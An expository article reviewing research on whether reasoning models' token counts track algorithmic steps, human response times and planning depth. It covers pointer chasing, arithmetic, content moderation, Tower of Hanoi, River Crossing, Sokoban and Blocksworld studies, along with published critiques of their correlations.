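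In pointer chasing, each number in a list gives the position to go to next. With the list 3, 5, 4, 2, 1, a model that starts at position 1 finds 3, then 4, then 2, then 5. It can write one token per step, so ten tokens are enough for a chain of ten steps, even in a list of a hundred numbers. This is the clearest case of processing cost depending on the number of steps instead of the size of the problem. Tomlinson and colleagues prove that *k* tokens are enough for *k* steps, but not that all *k* are needed, and a model with several layers might follow several pointers in one pass. They also prove that a model with a fixed number of layers can't follow arbitrarily long chains without writing tokens along the way.

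### What GPT-5.2 and Gemini did

Tomlinson and colleagues then gave GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the first three tasks at six sizes, from 5 to 101, with 250 "yes" and 250 "no" problems at each size. They made the majority problems as close as possible, so a list of 25 digits had either 13 or 12 ones.

GPT-5.2's accuracy soon fell to chance with reasoning off, but was nearly perfect on all three tasks with reasoning on, where its token counts rose roughly linearly with problem size. Gemini used far more tokens, between 8,000 and 9,000 on majority and triplet matching at the largest size. For majority, which only requires counting, that is at least 80 tokens per digit in the list, yet Gemini got only about 75% of the larger majority problems right.

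The theory predicts a straight line, but finding one is weak support, because a model that writes something about every item in its input would also produce one. Limiting the tokens is more informative. With its internal reasoning off, GPT-5.2 had to write its reasoning in exactly 50, 100 or 200 words. On triplet matching and graph reachability, 50 or 100 words only partly restored its accuracy on larger problems, while 200 words made it nearly perfect even at the largest size. The test failed on the majority task because GPT-5.2 often refused to count step by step or jumped to a wrong total.

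Tomlinson and colleagues also tried three tasks that are easy in their idealised model. When GPT-5.2 had to find the largest number in a list or check whether two strings of digits were equal, its token use levelled off as the input grew. When it had to find the rightmost even number, its token use stayed far below the level on the harder tasks but kept rising, although in theory the task doesn't require this. The researchers suggest that real models have trouble keeping track of positions, which the idealised model does perfectly.

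### A one-sided test

A proven minimum makes it possible to draw a conclusion from low token use:

1. Any model whose information flow has certain limits needs at least *c*(*n*) tokens to solve every problem of size *n* in a family.
2. A particular model reliably solves problems of size *n* from this family with far fewer tokens.
3. So it had some of the answers stored, or the problems it met were easier than the hardest in the family, or its information flow doesn't have those limits.

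Storage is the explanation of interest, but the experimenter has to rule out the other two. The minimum applies to the worst case, and many problems have a shortcut. In one of Tomlinson and colleagues' graph problems, a single link leads directly from the start to the goal, so GPT-5.2 could answer without searching. A rough estimate would likewise be enough for a list with 90 ones and 11 zeros. If the problems were new, randomly generated and free of such shortcuts, the only remaining question would be whether the idealised model describes the real one.

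Theorists disagree about how many tokens a model must write to solve a given task, partly because they assume different kinds of attention. Tomlinson and colleagues' model can tell whether a list has an even number of 1s without writing any intermediate results. A 2025 proof by Bavandpour and colleagues assumes a stricter kind of attention, under which the same task requires a number of tokens proportional to the length of the input. The proof sets the same minimum for multiplication, yet GPT-5.5 multiplies four-digit numbers almost perfectly without writing any intermediate results. It is unlikely to have memorized the answers, because the table of products would be so large. Either four digits are too few for the minimum to matter, or GPT-5.5's attention is less strict than the proof assumes.

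High token use doesn't support a similar conclusion, because a model can exceed the minimum by repeating itself, checking an answer it already has, or being wordy. Gemini's 80 tokens per digit don't show that it did 80 steps of useful work on each digit.

Researchers have few proven minimums for the number of tokens a model needs to solve a planning problem. Tomlinson and colleagues point out that if every algorithm for a problem needs at least *t*(*n*) steps on an input of length *n*, a model needs at least about *t*(*n*) / *n*² tokens, because one pass takes about *n*² steps. But researchers have rarely proved that every algorithm for a specific problem needs more than about *n* steps, and for *n* steps the formula gives a minimum of only about 1/*n* tokens. Finding the shortest plan in Blocksworld is NP-complete, so if a model always found it with a number of tokens that grew only as a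 fixed power of the number of blocks, P would equal NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Even so, this doesn't give a minimum for a puzzle of a particular size, such as five or fifty blocks.

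## Do reasoning models spend more tokens where people take longer?

De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2025), in *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, compared people with DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, on seven kinds of problem. For each problem they took people's average response time and the number of tokens in R1's reasoning trace. Some of the human times came from earlier studies. Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, describe the human samples for six of the tasks, and Han-yu Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, gives the number of attempts for the seventh, a set of visual puzzles called ARC:

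| Task | What people had to do | Problems | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic in digits | Work out the answer | 84 | 60 for both kinds of arithmetic |
| Arithmetic in words | Work out the answer | 84 | (as above) |
| Syllogisms | Draw a deductive conclusion | 32 | 24 |
| Formal logic | Judge whether statements are consistent | 20 | 84 |
| Relational reasoning | Combine comparisons, such as A > B and B > C | 84 | 310 |
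| Intuitive reasoning | Judge causes in short stories | 144 | 58 |
| ARC | Infer how coloured grids change, then apply the rule | 400 | 4,091 attempts |

Within a task, R1 usually wrote longer traces on the problems that took people longer. The average correlation was 0.57, and *Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty* (Davidson, 2026) gives a range of 0.34 to 0.89. Across tasks, the correlation between average times and average token counts was 0.97. According to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*, arithmetic took people the least time and models the fewest tokens, while ARC took the most of both. Five other open reasoning models showed similar patterns.

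The average correlation of 0.57 within tasks is better evidence than the 0.97 across tasks, because it compares problems of the same kind. The 0.97 rests on seven points, which range from short sums to puzzles with whole grids of coloured squares, so almost any measure of task size would put them in roughly the right order. It also doesn't show whether the model writes more on the individual problems that take people longer. Suppose three tasks take people 5, 20 and 60 seconds on average, and a model writes 500, 2,000 and 6,000 tokens on them. The correlation across tasks is perfect, even if within each task the model writes most on the problems that people solve fastest.

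Groen and Parkman worked out in advance how many counts each problem should take, then compared those numbers with children's times. De Varda and colleagues compared people's times with models' token counts, so a high correlation doesn't show that either measure rises with the number of steps. It also doesn't show how many more tokens a model writes when people take longer, since a model that writes ten extra tokens on a hard problem could have the same correlation as one that writes a thousand.

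### Longer problems and ordinary models

Long problems take people longer to read, and a model may write more about them because they contain more to write about. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* shows how large the first effect can be. Its 160 problems were all short texts, yet the length of the text had a correlation of 0.67 with people's response times. If trace length had a correlation of 0.5 with text length, traces and times would correlate at

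0.67 × 0.5 ≈ 0.33

without any other connection between them.

Researchers deal with this by calculating a *partial correlation*, which removes the part of each measure that problem length predicts:

partial *r* = (*r*<sub>TH</sub> − *r*<sub>TL</sub> × *r*<sub>HL</sub>) / √((1 − *r*<sub>TL</sub>²)(1 − *r*<sub>HL</sub>²))

T is the token count, H the human response time and L the length of the problem. In the example above, a raw correlation of 0.57 would shrink to 0.37. In the abductive-reasoning study, every model's token counts still correlated with people's times after this correction, so reading time doesn't fully explain the correlation.

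Training a model to reason may also matter less than the headline result suggests. In the abductive-reasoning study, the partial correlation was 0.33 for R1 and 0.20 for DeepSeek-V3, a related model without that training, and the difference was not reliable. The gap was clearer in Wang's reanalysis of the ARC data, where correlations with people's times on the puzzles were 0.16 to 0.30 for five reasoning models and −0.05 for V3. But V3 solved only 4.5% of the puzzles, so it may have had no useful way to start.

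### Would the model have got there anyway?

Three letters to the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which published the study, questioned what the correlations mean. De Varda and colleagues replied to each.

Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026), in *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, tested whether the length of the trace affects the answer. They gave GPT-OSS-120B six of the tasks at low, medium and high effort, and with no trace. Accuracy hardly changed on five of the six. They also compared 12 sums with one- or two-digit numbers. People took longer on the two-digit sums, but the model wrote about the same number of tokens for both.

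Their explanation is that developers train reasoning models on examples in which harder problems come with longer solutions. A model could then learn to write more about hard problems without needing the extra text. They compare this with Centaur, a language model that its developers promoted as a guide to theories of human cognition. Centaur repeated 256 digits perfectly in a test of memory span, which shows that a model can fit existing human data and still behave quite unlike a person when the task changes.

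When accuracy is near 100%, longer traces have little room to improve it, but a drop from removing the trace would still be visible. So GPT-OSS-120B probably didn't need its trace to get the answer on most of these tasks. This is unsurprising for arithmetic, given how much recent models can do in a single forward pass. But the abductive-reasoning study found that more effort improved accuracy on the hardest third of its problems, so whether the model needs its trace may depend on how hard the problems are for it.

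In their reply, de Varda and colleagues argued that trace length is linked to accuracy and increases with the main dimensions of problem complexity, such as how many numbers there are to add. They also said that very easy sums are close to a floor, so their token counts have little room to differ. The reply addresses the comparison of one- and two-digit sums better than it addresses the missing traces, because a model may well write more on harder problems without needing what it writes.

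Yueqing Hu's letter raised a different doubt, that a trace might be "performative scaffolding", text that shapes what the model writes next without representing the computation that produces the answer. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes independent evidence from a 2025 study of open reasoning models, in which 30–60% of the steps in their traces had minimal effect on the answers to maths problems.

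De Varda and colleagues replied that a trace needn't be faithful for its length to predict how long people take. People's accounts of their own thinking aren't fully reliable either, yet researchers still use response times. De Varda had already told MIT News that the traces often contain errors or nonsense even when the answer is right, and that the real computation probably happens in some non-linguistic form. The reply is a fair defence of the correlation, but it removes one reason to care about it. If the computation isn't in the text, a trace with twice as many tokens needn't contain twice as many steps.

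Marin Dujmović argued in a letter that similar behaviour in two systems doesn't show that they share a mechanism. Dujmović compared a bird with a car. Both take longer on longer journeys, for instance, but the bird flaps its wings and the car burns fuel. Pylyshyn distinguished strong equivalence from weak for the same reason.

De Varda and colleagues accepted the distinction and said that the correlation is worth explaining whatever the mechanism. They place the similarity at the *rational* level, meaning that people and models both put in effort roughly where the problem requires it, perhaps through quite different steps. They can defend this claim, but not the much stronger one that models reason as people do.

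### Turning the effort up and down

Hu and Wang then asked whether the match between tokens and times depends on a model's effort setting. They ran GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B at low, medium and high effort on all the tasks except ARC. They reasoned that changing the setting might disrupt the match if it came only from a tendency to write at length.

The average correlation between token counts and human response times within a task was about 0.51 at every effort setting, and the correlation across tasks stayed between 0.887 and 0.893. Hu and Wang concluded that training determines how a model distributes its tokens, while the effort setting only caps how many it may use.

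But the effort setting barely changed the length of the traces. On arithmetic, the models wrote about as many tokens at high effort as at low effort, and the differences on the other tasks were modest. Hu and Wang say that an unchanged correlation would be uninformative if the setting had failed to change trace length, which is what happened on arithmetic.

The statistics are also inconclusive, so the stable correlations are weak evidence about effort. The three comparisons between settings gave Bayes factors of 0.41 to 0.43, so the data were about 2.4 times as likely if the setting made no difference to the match as if it did. That is below the ratio of three conventionally counted as moderate evidence. Each comparison had only 12 pairs of correlations, one for each model on each task.

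Hu and Wang's arithmetic contrasts are more useful, because they compare easier and harder sums directly. Following the reply to Vankov and colleagues, they looked at four differences:

- subtraction or addition;
- carrying or no carrying, as in 38 + 25 and 34 + 25;
- three numbers or two;
- two-digit numbers or one-digit numbers.

They tested each with problems in digits and in words. The models used more tokens on the harder kind in 47 of 48 comparisons. That count overstates the evidence because it includes each comparison at three effort settings, which hardly changed the traces, so it is closer to 16 comparisons repeated three times. Even so, the harder kind took more tokens in all 16 comparisons at low effort, which is hard to attribute to chance.

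Extra numbers had a large effect on both people and models, but two-digit numbers had a less consistent effect. The only exception among the 48 was GPT-OSS-20B at high effort, which wrote no more on two-digit than on one-digit problems in words. Vankov and colleagues' finding may partly reflect the small number of sums they looked at.

Carrying is the most informative of the four. The two sums in the example have the same number of digits and take equally long to read, but only 38 + 25 needs a carry. People were reliably slower on problems that needed a carry when the problems were in digits, but not when they were in words. GPT-OSS-120B wrote reliably more when a problem in digits needed a carry, at all three settings. For the two models together, the effect was weaker in digits (*p* ≈ 0.08) and not reliable in words.

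The carrying effect shows that the models learned something fairly specific, because a model that only wrote more about longer inputs wouldn't show it. The effect doesn't rule out Vankov and colleagues' explanation, though, because a model that had learned from examples to write more about sums with a carry would show it too.

### Choosing between two offensive posts

Training examples are less likely to explain a model's trace lengths when the task is unlike the problems developers typically use to teach reasoning. Davidson used such a task, content moderation, which often has no correct answer. Each of 1,854 American adults saw 15 pairs of invented social media posts and chose the post in each pair that was more likely to break a hate speech policy. Davidson gave the same pairs to six reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

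The posts varied in topic, the apparent race and gender of the user, the number of likes and replies, and, most importantly, which slur they contained, if any. Choosing between two posts is easy when one contains a racist slur and the other contains no slur, but harder when both contain the same slur, because people have to compare other features. Davidson could therefore set the difficulty in advance instead of inferring it from how long people took.

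People took 31% longer when the two posts had the same slur, and the models wrote 51% to 306% more tokens. Some of Gemini's extra text seems to have been about the posts' topic and their likes and replies. Summaries of its reasoning mentioned the topic in 95% of cases when the slurs were the same and in 78% when they differed, and they also mentioned likes and replies more often when the slurs were the same.

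For single decisions, the correlation between a person's time and a model's token count was only 0.15 to 0.19. One person's time on one pair is very noisy. Davidson estimated that even a perfect measure of how each feature of the posts affects response times would reach only about 0.26. Averaging over similar pairs removes much of the noise:

| Pairs grouped by | Groups | Correlation across the six models | Highest possible, given noise in the human times |
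|---|---|---|---|
| Slurs, topics and users | 4,284 | 0.35–0.41 | 0.43 |
| Slurs and topics | 420 | 0.74–0.80 | 0.88 |
| Slurs only | 28 | 0.85–0.93 | 0.99 |

Averaging alone doesn't create a high correlation. When Davidson put pairs into random groups of the same sizes, the correlations stayed at 0.14 to 0.19. The difference between identical and different slurs also doesn't fully explain the correlation in the bottom row, which was still 0.72 to 0.88 without the identical pairs.

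This is good evidence that models write more when a choice is harder, but poor evidence about the number of steps, because the task has no fixed number of them. Krajbich and colleagues showed that people take longer to choose between options they find about equally good, and two posts with the same slur are almost by design about equally offensive. A model's trace may likewise grow because the model goes back and forth between two close options, rather than because it works through a longer derivation.

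### Phones at the renaissance fair

The abductive-reasoning study also uses problems without an obvious formal structure. *Abductive reasoning* means finding the best explanation for inconclusive facts. In one item, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and later "they had to make it seem like part of the act". The possible explanations are that Alec jumped up in front of everyone or that his phone rang during a performance, and the second explains more.

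In an online experiment, 120 people each answered 40 of 160 such items. After controlling for length, the token counts of seven reasoning models correlated with people's times at 0.23 to 0.55, with GPT-OSS-120B the highest. Averaging a model's token counts over many runs raised the correlation. For GPT-OSS-20B, it rose from 0.41 to 0.55 with 25 runs and some randomness in the model's word choice. A single trace is a noisy measure, as is one person's time, so correlations from single runs probably understate how closely token counts track people's times.

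The study uses this task because an item's form doesn't reveal how hard it is. With syllogisms, a model could learn that "some A are not B" usually marks a hard item and write more whenever those words appear. The study argues that difficulty in this task arises only from searching over what each explanation would account for. That claim is too strong, because two explanations may be close in plausibility, and the trace may then be long for the same reason as in content moderation. Longer traces would show that the model responded to the difficulty of the choice, but not that it had carried out a search.

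### Is training like practice?

R1 and models like it learn to reason partly by *reinforcement learning*. The model tries many problems, and training makes the kinds of text that led to correct answers more likely. Davidson points out that this weakens the claim that models merely copy the length of worked examples, because a model can learn this way without any worked examples. But most developers use both reinforcement learning and worked examples, so it's unclear from the available models which one produced the match. Davidson suggests comparing models trained from the same starting point with and without reinforcement learning.

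Hu and Wang, citing Logan, suggest that thousands of rounds of training give the model a settled way of distributing its tokens, much as practice gives a person a settled skill. They report that the match with people weakens considerably when a smaller model learns by copying a reasoning model's traces, and they take this as a sign that the rewards matter.

In Logan's study, practice on alphabet arithmetic flattened the slope almost to zero because people came to remember the answers. Trained reasoning models, by contrast, still write more on harder problems, so they haven't mainly learned to remember the answers to those problems. A better comparison might be a student who has sat many exams and knows roughly how long to spend on each kind of question. The student would spend longer on questions that look hard, whether or not the extra time helped.

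In his other test, Logan changed the letters, and almost all of the speed disappeared. Content moderation is a rough equivalent for the models, because reinforcement learning mostly uses problems whose answers a program can check. The models still wrote more on the harder pairs of posts, and they can't have learned a length for each of those pairs. Davidson allows that they may have learned to write more about ambiguous comparisons in general.

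### What else is in a response time

All these studies use people's response times as the standard, but response times don't measure only computation. Davidson lists reading, attention, deliberation and hand movement among the things they include. In arithmetic, they also include the time people take to recall answers, which can be longer for larger problems.

So a model's tokens could match people's times even if one retrieved its answers and the other computed them. Suppose people remember every single-digit sum and take longer to recall the larger ones, while a model counts up in its trace, writing a line for each step. Recall times and token counts would both rise with the size of the numbers, and the correlation between them could be very high. It would also be high if the model remembered the answers too and had learned to write more about large numbers.

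The carrying contrast has the same weakness. A column needs a carry only if its digits add up to 10 or more, so sums with a carry tend to have larger digits. People solving 38 + 25 instead of 34 + 25 have to carry a 1, but they also have to find 8 + 5 instead of 4 + 5. Some of their extra time may go on recalling a harder fact. To compare the steps alone, an experimenter would have to choose problems whose single-digit sums people recall equally quickly.

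### Similar difficulty, similar spending, similar process

People often conflate three claims about these results: that similar problems are hard for models and people, that models write more when a problem is harder, and, most ambitiously, that models work out their answers as people do.

Errors provide evidence, independent of token counts, that similar items are difficult for people and models. In the abductive-reasoning study, people got 82.5% right on the items that R1 answered correctly and only 47.8% right on the items it got wrong, which is about what they would score by guessing. Across items, the share of models that answered correctly correlated at 0.67 with the share of people who did, after controlling for length. If the models had simply memorised the answers to this public set of items, they should have got nearly all of them right.

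The claim that models write more when a problem is harder also has good support, at least on the tasks tested so far. The best evidence comes from comparisons where researchers knew the difficulty in advance, such as extra numbers to add or two posts with the same slur. Most of what Vankov and colleagues found doesn't undermine the claim, because it doesn't require the extra tokens to be useful.

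None of this shows that models work as people do, and Wang's reanalysis gives some reason to doubt it. Wang compared attempts at the same problem instead of different problems. On ARC, people's successful attempts lasted about 27% longer than their failed ones, while the models' traces were longer on failed attempts. Each model tried each problem only once, so the model result compares different models on the same problem. The intuitive-reasoning task showed the same pattern, though the human difference wasn't reliable. On relational reasoning, the models made very few errors, and the direction of their result depended on the analysis.

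Wang suggests that people stop when further work seems unlikely to help, whereas models often keep going. Records of people's attempts at ARC partly fit this. Among failed attempts, the fastest quarter had a median of 16 grid changes and the slowest quarter had 79, so some people seem to have given up early while others worked hard and still failed. An average response time on a hard problem therefore mixes the time taken to solve it with the time taken to give up.

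## Do token counts grow with search depth in planning problems?

A planning problem can take a lot of work because its solution is long or because the solution is hard to find, and token counts may rise for either reason. *Plan length* is the number of actions in the plan, and the *branching factor* is the number of actions available at each point. Together they limit how many states a search could examine. The number it does examine, called *nodes expanded*, also depends on how well the search chooses what to try next. The tokens needed to follow a known procedure should rise with plan length, and the tokens needed to write out a search should rise with nodes expanded.

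*Search depth* is how many actions ahead a search has to look. When a search finds a shortest plan, its depth equals the plan's length, so token counts that grow with depth are consistent with both executing a procedure and searching.

The Tower of Hanoi shows that a plan can be long without requiring a hard search. Disks of different sizes sit on one of three pegs, and the task is to move them all to another peg, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *N* disks the shortest solution has 2*ᴺ* − 1 moves, so eight disks take 255. The rules almost always allow three moves, but a simple procedure determines which one to make. The solver moves the smallest disk on every other turn, always to the next peg in the same direction. On the turns between, the solver makes the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disk. Someone who knows this procedure can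 make all 255 moves without comparing alternatives.

### Where people pause

A different way to solve the puzzle is to work back from the largest disk. To move disk 4 to the target peg, a person first has to get disk 3 out of the way, which means moving disk 2, which means moving disk 1. The person sets four goals before touching anything. Later moves need fewer new goals, because many of the decisions are already made:

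| Move in the four-disk puzzle | New goals just before it |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4 |
| 9 | 3 |
| 5 and 13 | 2 |
| 3, 7, 11 and 15 | 1 |
| All even-numbered moves | 0 |

In the early 1990s, John Anderson and several colleagues found that people pause longer before moves that require new subgoals. In *Tower of Hanoi: Evidence for the Cost of Goal Retrieval* (2001), Anderson and Scott Douglass argued that returning to an earlier goal also takes time.

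The total time would not show this pattern. The goals in the table add up to 15, the same as the number of moves, and the two totals are equal for any number of disks. Suppose each move takes one second to make and each new goal takes two seconds to work out. The person who works back from the largest disk then needs 45 seconds for four disks and 93 for five. Someone who follows the smallest-disk procedure at a steady three seconds per move needs the same time. But the first person spends nine seconds on move 1 and one second on move 2, while the second spends three seconds on each.

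The pauses are evidence that people choose some moves because they clear the way for others. Someone who had learned this method from a teacher would pause in the same places, so the pauses don't show whether people discovered it themselves. Most studies of language models report only the total number of tokens, which is like recording a person's total time without recording when they paused.

### Nodes expanded and o1-preview

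OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. Within a week Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, had tested it on 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks. The shortest plans had between 2 and 16 steps, with picking a block up and putting it down counted as separate steps. The model solved 97.8% of the problems, but its token counts did not track the number of nodes a search would need to expand.

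Valmeekam and colleagues also gave the model the same problems with the actions renamed to words such as "attack" and "feast". On these problems, the average number of reasoning tokens did correlate with the length of the shortest plan.

This is weak evidence that o1-preview wasn't writing out an unguided search. The token counts levelled off on longer problems, and the researchers suspected that OpenAI had limited the number of tokens per problem. The puzzles were also small, with only 501 possible arrangements of five blocks. And the number of nodes expanded depends on the search program, so a model that searched in a different order would expand a different number.

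On average, o1-preview took 40 seconds on ordinary Blocksworld, 83 seconds on the version with misleading words and 111 seconds on a version with random strings of letters. The three versions have the same plan lengths, branching factors and number of nodes to expand, so the wording alone more than doubled the time. A researcher who compared o1-preview's times across different puzzles could easily mistake unfamiliar wording for a larger search.

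### Fewer tokens on harder puzzles

*The Illusion of Thinking*, a 2025 paper by Apple researchers, tested reasoning models on four puzzles that get harder as pieces are added: the Tower of Hanoi, Blocksworld, a puzzle about swapping two rows of checkers, and River Crossing, in which pairs of actors and agents share a small boat. The models at first wrote more as the puzzles grew, but close to the size at which accuracy fell to zero, they wrote less, although most were far below their token limits. The drop was largest in OpenAI's o3-mini and smaller in Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

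Plan length was a poor guide to which puzzles the models could solve. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect on the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves. It failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11 moves, and usually broke a rule by about the fourth. The Apple researchers suggest that the models had seen few larger River Crossing puzzles in training because the web contains few examples.

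*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a comment that Claude Opus largely drafted, raised several objections to the study. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds three, yet the study counted these cases as failures. The Blocksworld instructions asked for the shortest plan, which is much harder to find than any working plan, although the study accepted any plan that worked. The full list of moves for the Tower of Hanoi also grows quickly with the number of disks. At ten tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for 12 disks but not 13. Lawsen quotes output in which a model stopped partway through the list and gave the answer's length as the reason.

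The first objection was right, and the Apple researchers removed the impossible crossings from a revised version, along with puzzles that had more than 12 disks. But length doesn't explain the failures with eight disks, where the whole list needs only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen accepts that accuracy collapses well before the limit and suggests that the models cut their answers short because of inaccurate estimates of the available room. That could explain an incomplete list, but with eight disks the models made wrong moves, the first typically around move 40 of 255.

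Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. They nearly always got it right in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran only a few trials. The same program works for three disks or thirty, while the solution grows from 7 moves to over a billion. A model that answers with a program should therefore use almost the same number of tokens for any number of disks, even though it has stored a procedure and none of the solutions. A nearly constant token count is evidence that a model retrieved a stored solution only if the model has to carry out the steps itself.

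The Apple researchers tried to separate finding a solution from carrying it out. They put a solution method into the prompt for the Tower of Hanoi and for the checkers puzzle, and accuracy collapsed at about the same puzzle size as before. If the models had failed because they couldn't find the method, giving it to them should have helped. For the Tower of Hanoi, this is fairly good evidence that the difficulty was executing a long procedure without a slip. The checkers result is weaker evidence, because the method in the prompt was itself a search that tries each legal move and goes back if it leads nowhere.

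Comparing token counts would have been more useful here than comparing accuracy. On puzzles that a model can solve with or without being given the procedure, it should write much less when given the procedure if it normally searches, but about the same amount if it already knows the procedure.

### Giving up, or running out of road

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. To address the objection about length, they asked for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, continuing each time from where the model had stopped. The model still failed from about eight disks, and its total token count fell there too.

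That total is misleading because a run ends at the first mistake, so an early mistake lowers it. The researchers therefore also looked at the average number of tokens per request, which doesn't depend on when the run ends. This average fell too, which they interpret as the model recognising that the puzzle is too hard for it.

In another version, two copies of the model took turns and discussed the moves. They did worse than the model alone, struggling with as few as four disks. In most runs they made legal moves back and forth without getting closer to a solution. Their token use stayed high even when they failed, whereas the model working alone wrote less when it failed.

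Other models don't show the drop. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) tested four models on 21 kinds of grid-based logic puzzle at four difficulty levels. From the easiest level to the hardest, GPT-5's average token count rose from about 4,200 to 19,900, while its accuracy fell from 84% to 6%. Kimi K2's rose from 10,600 to 61,300, and it solved only 1% of the hardest puzzles.

Falling token use therefore occurs in some models under some conditions and is not a general limit on reasoning. But it does complicate any cost profile. The same problem arose in Wang's analysis of the ARC puzzles, because some people give up early. The obvious remedy is to count only the problems that a model solved, but the few solved problems at the hardest levels may be unusually easy, which would make the slope look shallower than it is.

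Berdoz and colleagues also looked at what the extra tokens were for. They broke each trace into separate claims, such as which number belongs in a cell, and recorded which claims the model had derived from which others. Longer traces contained proportionally more checking of solutions the model had already reached. So even a genuine rise in tokens may come from checking instead of search.

### A hundred pairs are easier than five

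The River Crossing results of Dellibarda Varela and colleagues come closest to separating plan length from difficulty. In these puzzles, actors and their agents cross a river by boat, and an actor may not be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. The researchers used only solvable puzzles, with 2 to 100 actor-agent pairs and boats that hold two, three or four people.

With a boat for four, Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably took 100 pairs across the river in up to 200 moves without using many tokens. It used the most tokens and was least successful with four and five pairs and a boat for three.

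The large puzzle has a long solution but needs no search. Each round takes two pairs across and brings one pair back. After 98 rounds only two pairs are left, and they cross together, for a total of 197 crossings. Every actor stays with their own agent throughout, so no crossing can break the rule. Five pairs with a boat for three need only 11 crossings, but that puzzle has no such routine, and most of the tempting moves leave an actor with another agent while their own is absent.

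In this puzzle, token counts follow neither plan length nor the number of nodes a simple search program would expand. If we treat the pairs as interchangeable, five pairs have at most 32 safe positions, counting which side the boat is on, and a hundred pairs have 602. An exhaustive search would finish the five-pair puzzle almost at once and would expand more nodes for the hundred pairs. Gemini may have lost track of the rules and kept rechecking them, or returned to positions it had already tried. Its token counts seem to reflect how hard the puzzle was for Gemini.

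Familiarity with a puzzle may affect token counts too. Three pairs with a boat for two also need 11 crossings, and Dellibarda Varela and colleagues report that the puzzles with a boat for two took few tokens. Plans of the same length therefore seem to have taken very different numbers of tokens. This may be because three pairs with a boat for two is the classic form of the riddle, and a model could remember one of its many published solutions.

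### A corridor with nothing to choose

Removing all choices from a planning problem shows whether token counts can rise without search. *SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026) does this with Sokoban, a game in which a player pushes boxes onto marked squares. Ordinary Sokoban is very hard because one bad push can make a level impossible. In the *SokoBench* version, the level is a straight corridor with the player at one end, the goal at the other and one box between them. The only solution is to keep moving in the same direction until the box reaches the goal.

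The corridors were between 5 and 100 squares long. The researchers fitted a straight line to each model's token counts, separately for correct and wrong answers:

| Model | Extra tokens per square, correct answers | Variance explained | Extra tokens per square, wrong answers | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 51.1 | 35% | 86.3 | 25% |
| GPT-5-mini | 29.8 | 62% | 55.2 | 14% |
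| GPT-OSS-120B | 39.4 | 40% | 85.9 | 12% |

Token use rose roughly in line with corridor length, with a lot of scatter. The models rarely solved corridors longer than about 50 squares, so the figures for correct answers mostly describe shorter corridors. None of the models wrote less on the corridors they failed. On long corridors, they often repeated the same thought until they hit the token limit.

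Monti and colleagues attribute most of the errors to counting. The map is a row of identical symbols, which a model has to count before it can determine how many moves to make. The slope may therefore mainly reflect the tokens used for each count, much as Groen and Parkman found that first graders took 410 milliseconds per count. It can't come from weighing alternatives, because there are none worth considering, so token counts can rise with plan length without any search.

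### Forty-seven tokens a step

Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) report the most detailed results on plan length in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*. They gave Gemini 3 Pro large Blocksworld puzzles, each with the rules and one solved example. They presented each puzzle as a shuffled list of facts, such as which block is on which, so the model had to work out how the blocks were stacked.

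They designed most of the puzzles so that a formula gives the length of the shortest plan. The goal is to build one tower out of certain target blocks. In these puzzles no two targets start in the same tower, so the blocks on top of each target can simply go on the table:

shortest plan = 2 × (blocks covering the targets) + 2 × (number of targets − 1)

Removing each covering block takes two steps, one to lift it off and one to put it down. Adding each target except the bottom one to the new tower then takes two steps.

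One puzzle has 50 blocks in six towers, and the goal is to put block 3 on block 16. Seven blocks cover block 3 and three cover block 16, so the shortest plan has

2 × (7 + 3) + 2 × (2 − 1) = 22 steps

Gemini 3 Pro found such a plan. The crude method of first putting every block on the table would have taken 90 steps, because 44 of the blocks start on top of another block.

Bohnet and colleagues plotted reasoning tokens against the length of the shortest plan, and the successful attempts fell close to a straight line with a slope of about 47 tokens per step. At that rate, the 22-step puzzle takes about 1,030 tokens and a 500-step puzzle about 23,500. Failed attempts tended to use more tokens than successful ones.

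The model's success depended on the kind of puzzle:

| What grew from puzzle to puzzle | Valid plans | Shortest possible |
|---|---|---|
| Height of the towers, with one target | 13 of 48 | 13 |
| Number of towers, with one target in each | 14 of 43 | 9 |
| Height, towers and targets together | 16 of 33 | 16 |
| Number of towers, with two targets in each | 18 of 50 | 5 |

The paper says the model tracks the shortest length with near-perfect precision. That is true for the first and third rows, but in the second row more than a third of the valid plans were too long, including one with 456 steps when 268 would have been enough.

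To check that the model wasn't relying on familiar words, Bohnet and colleagues also turned the first three kinds of puzzle into graph problems. The blocks became numbered nodes, the table became a "root", and the model had to detach and attach nodes under rules equivalent to those for blocks. It solved 41 of these 124 puzzles, compared with 43 in the original form, but it didn't always solve the same puzzles in both forms. For the graph version of the 22-step puzzle, it wrote a plan of the right length that didn't work. It also solved the graph version of a puzzle that needed 1,284 steps, after failing the Blocksworld version.

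### What the straight line can rule out

Bohnet and colleagues conclude that the model carries out a step-by-step simulation in its trace, and at one point they call this executing a search algorithm. Summaries of the model's reasoning fit the description of step-by-step simulation. In the 22-step puzzle, the model lists the blocks above block 3, then those above block 16, and then writes out the steps in order.

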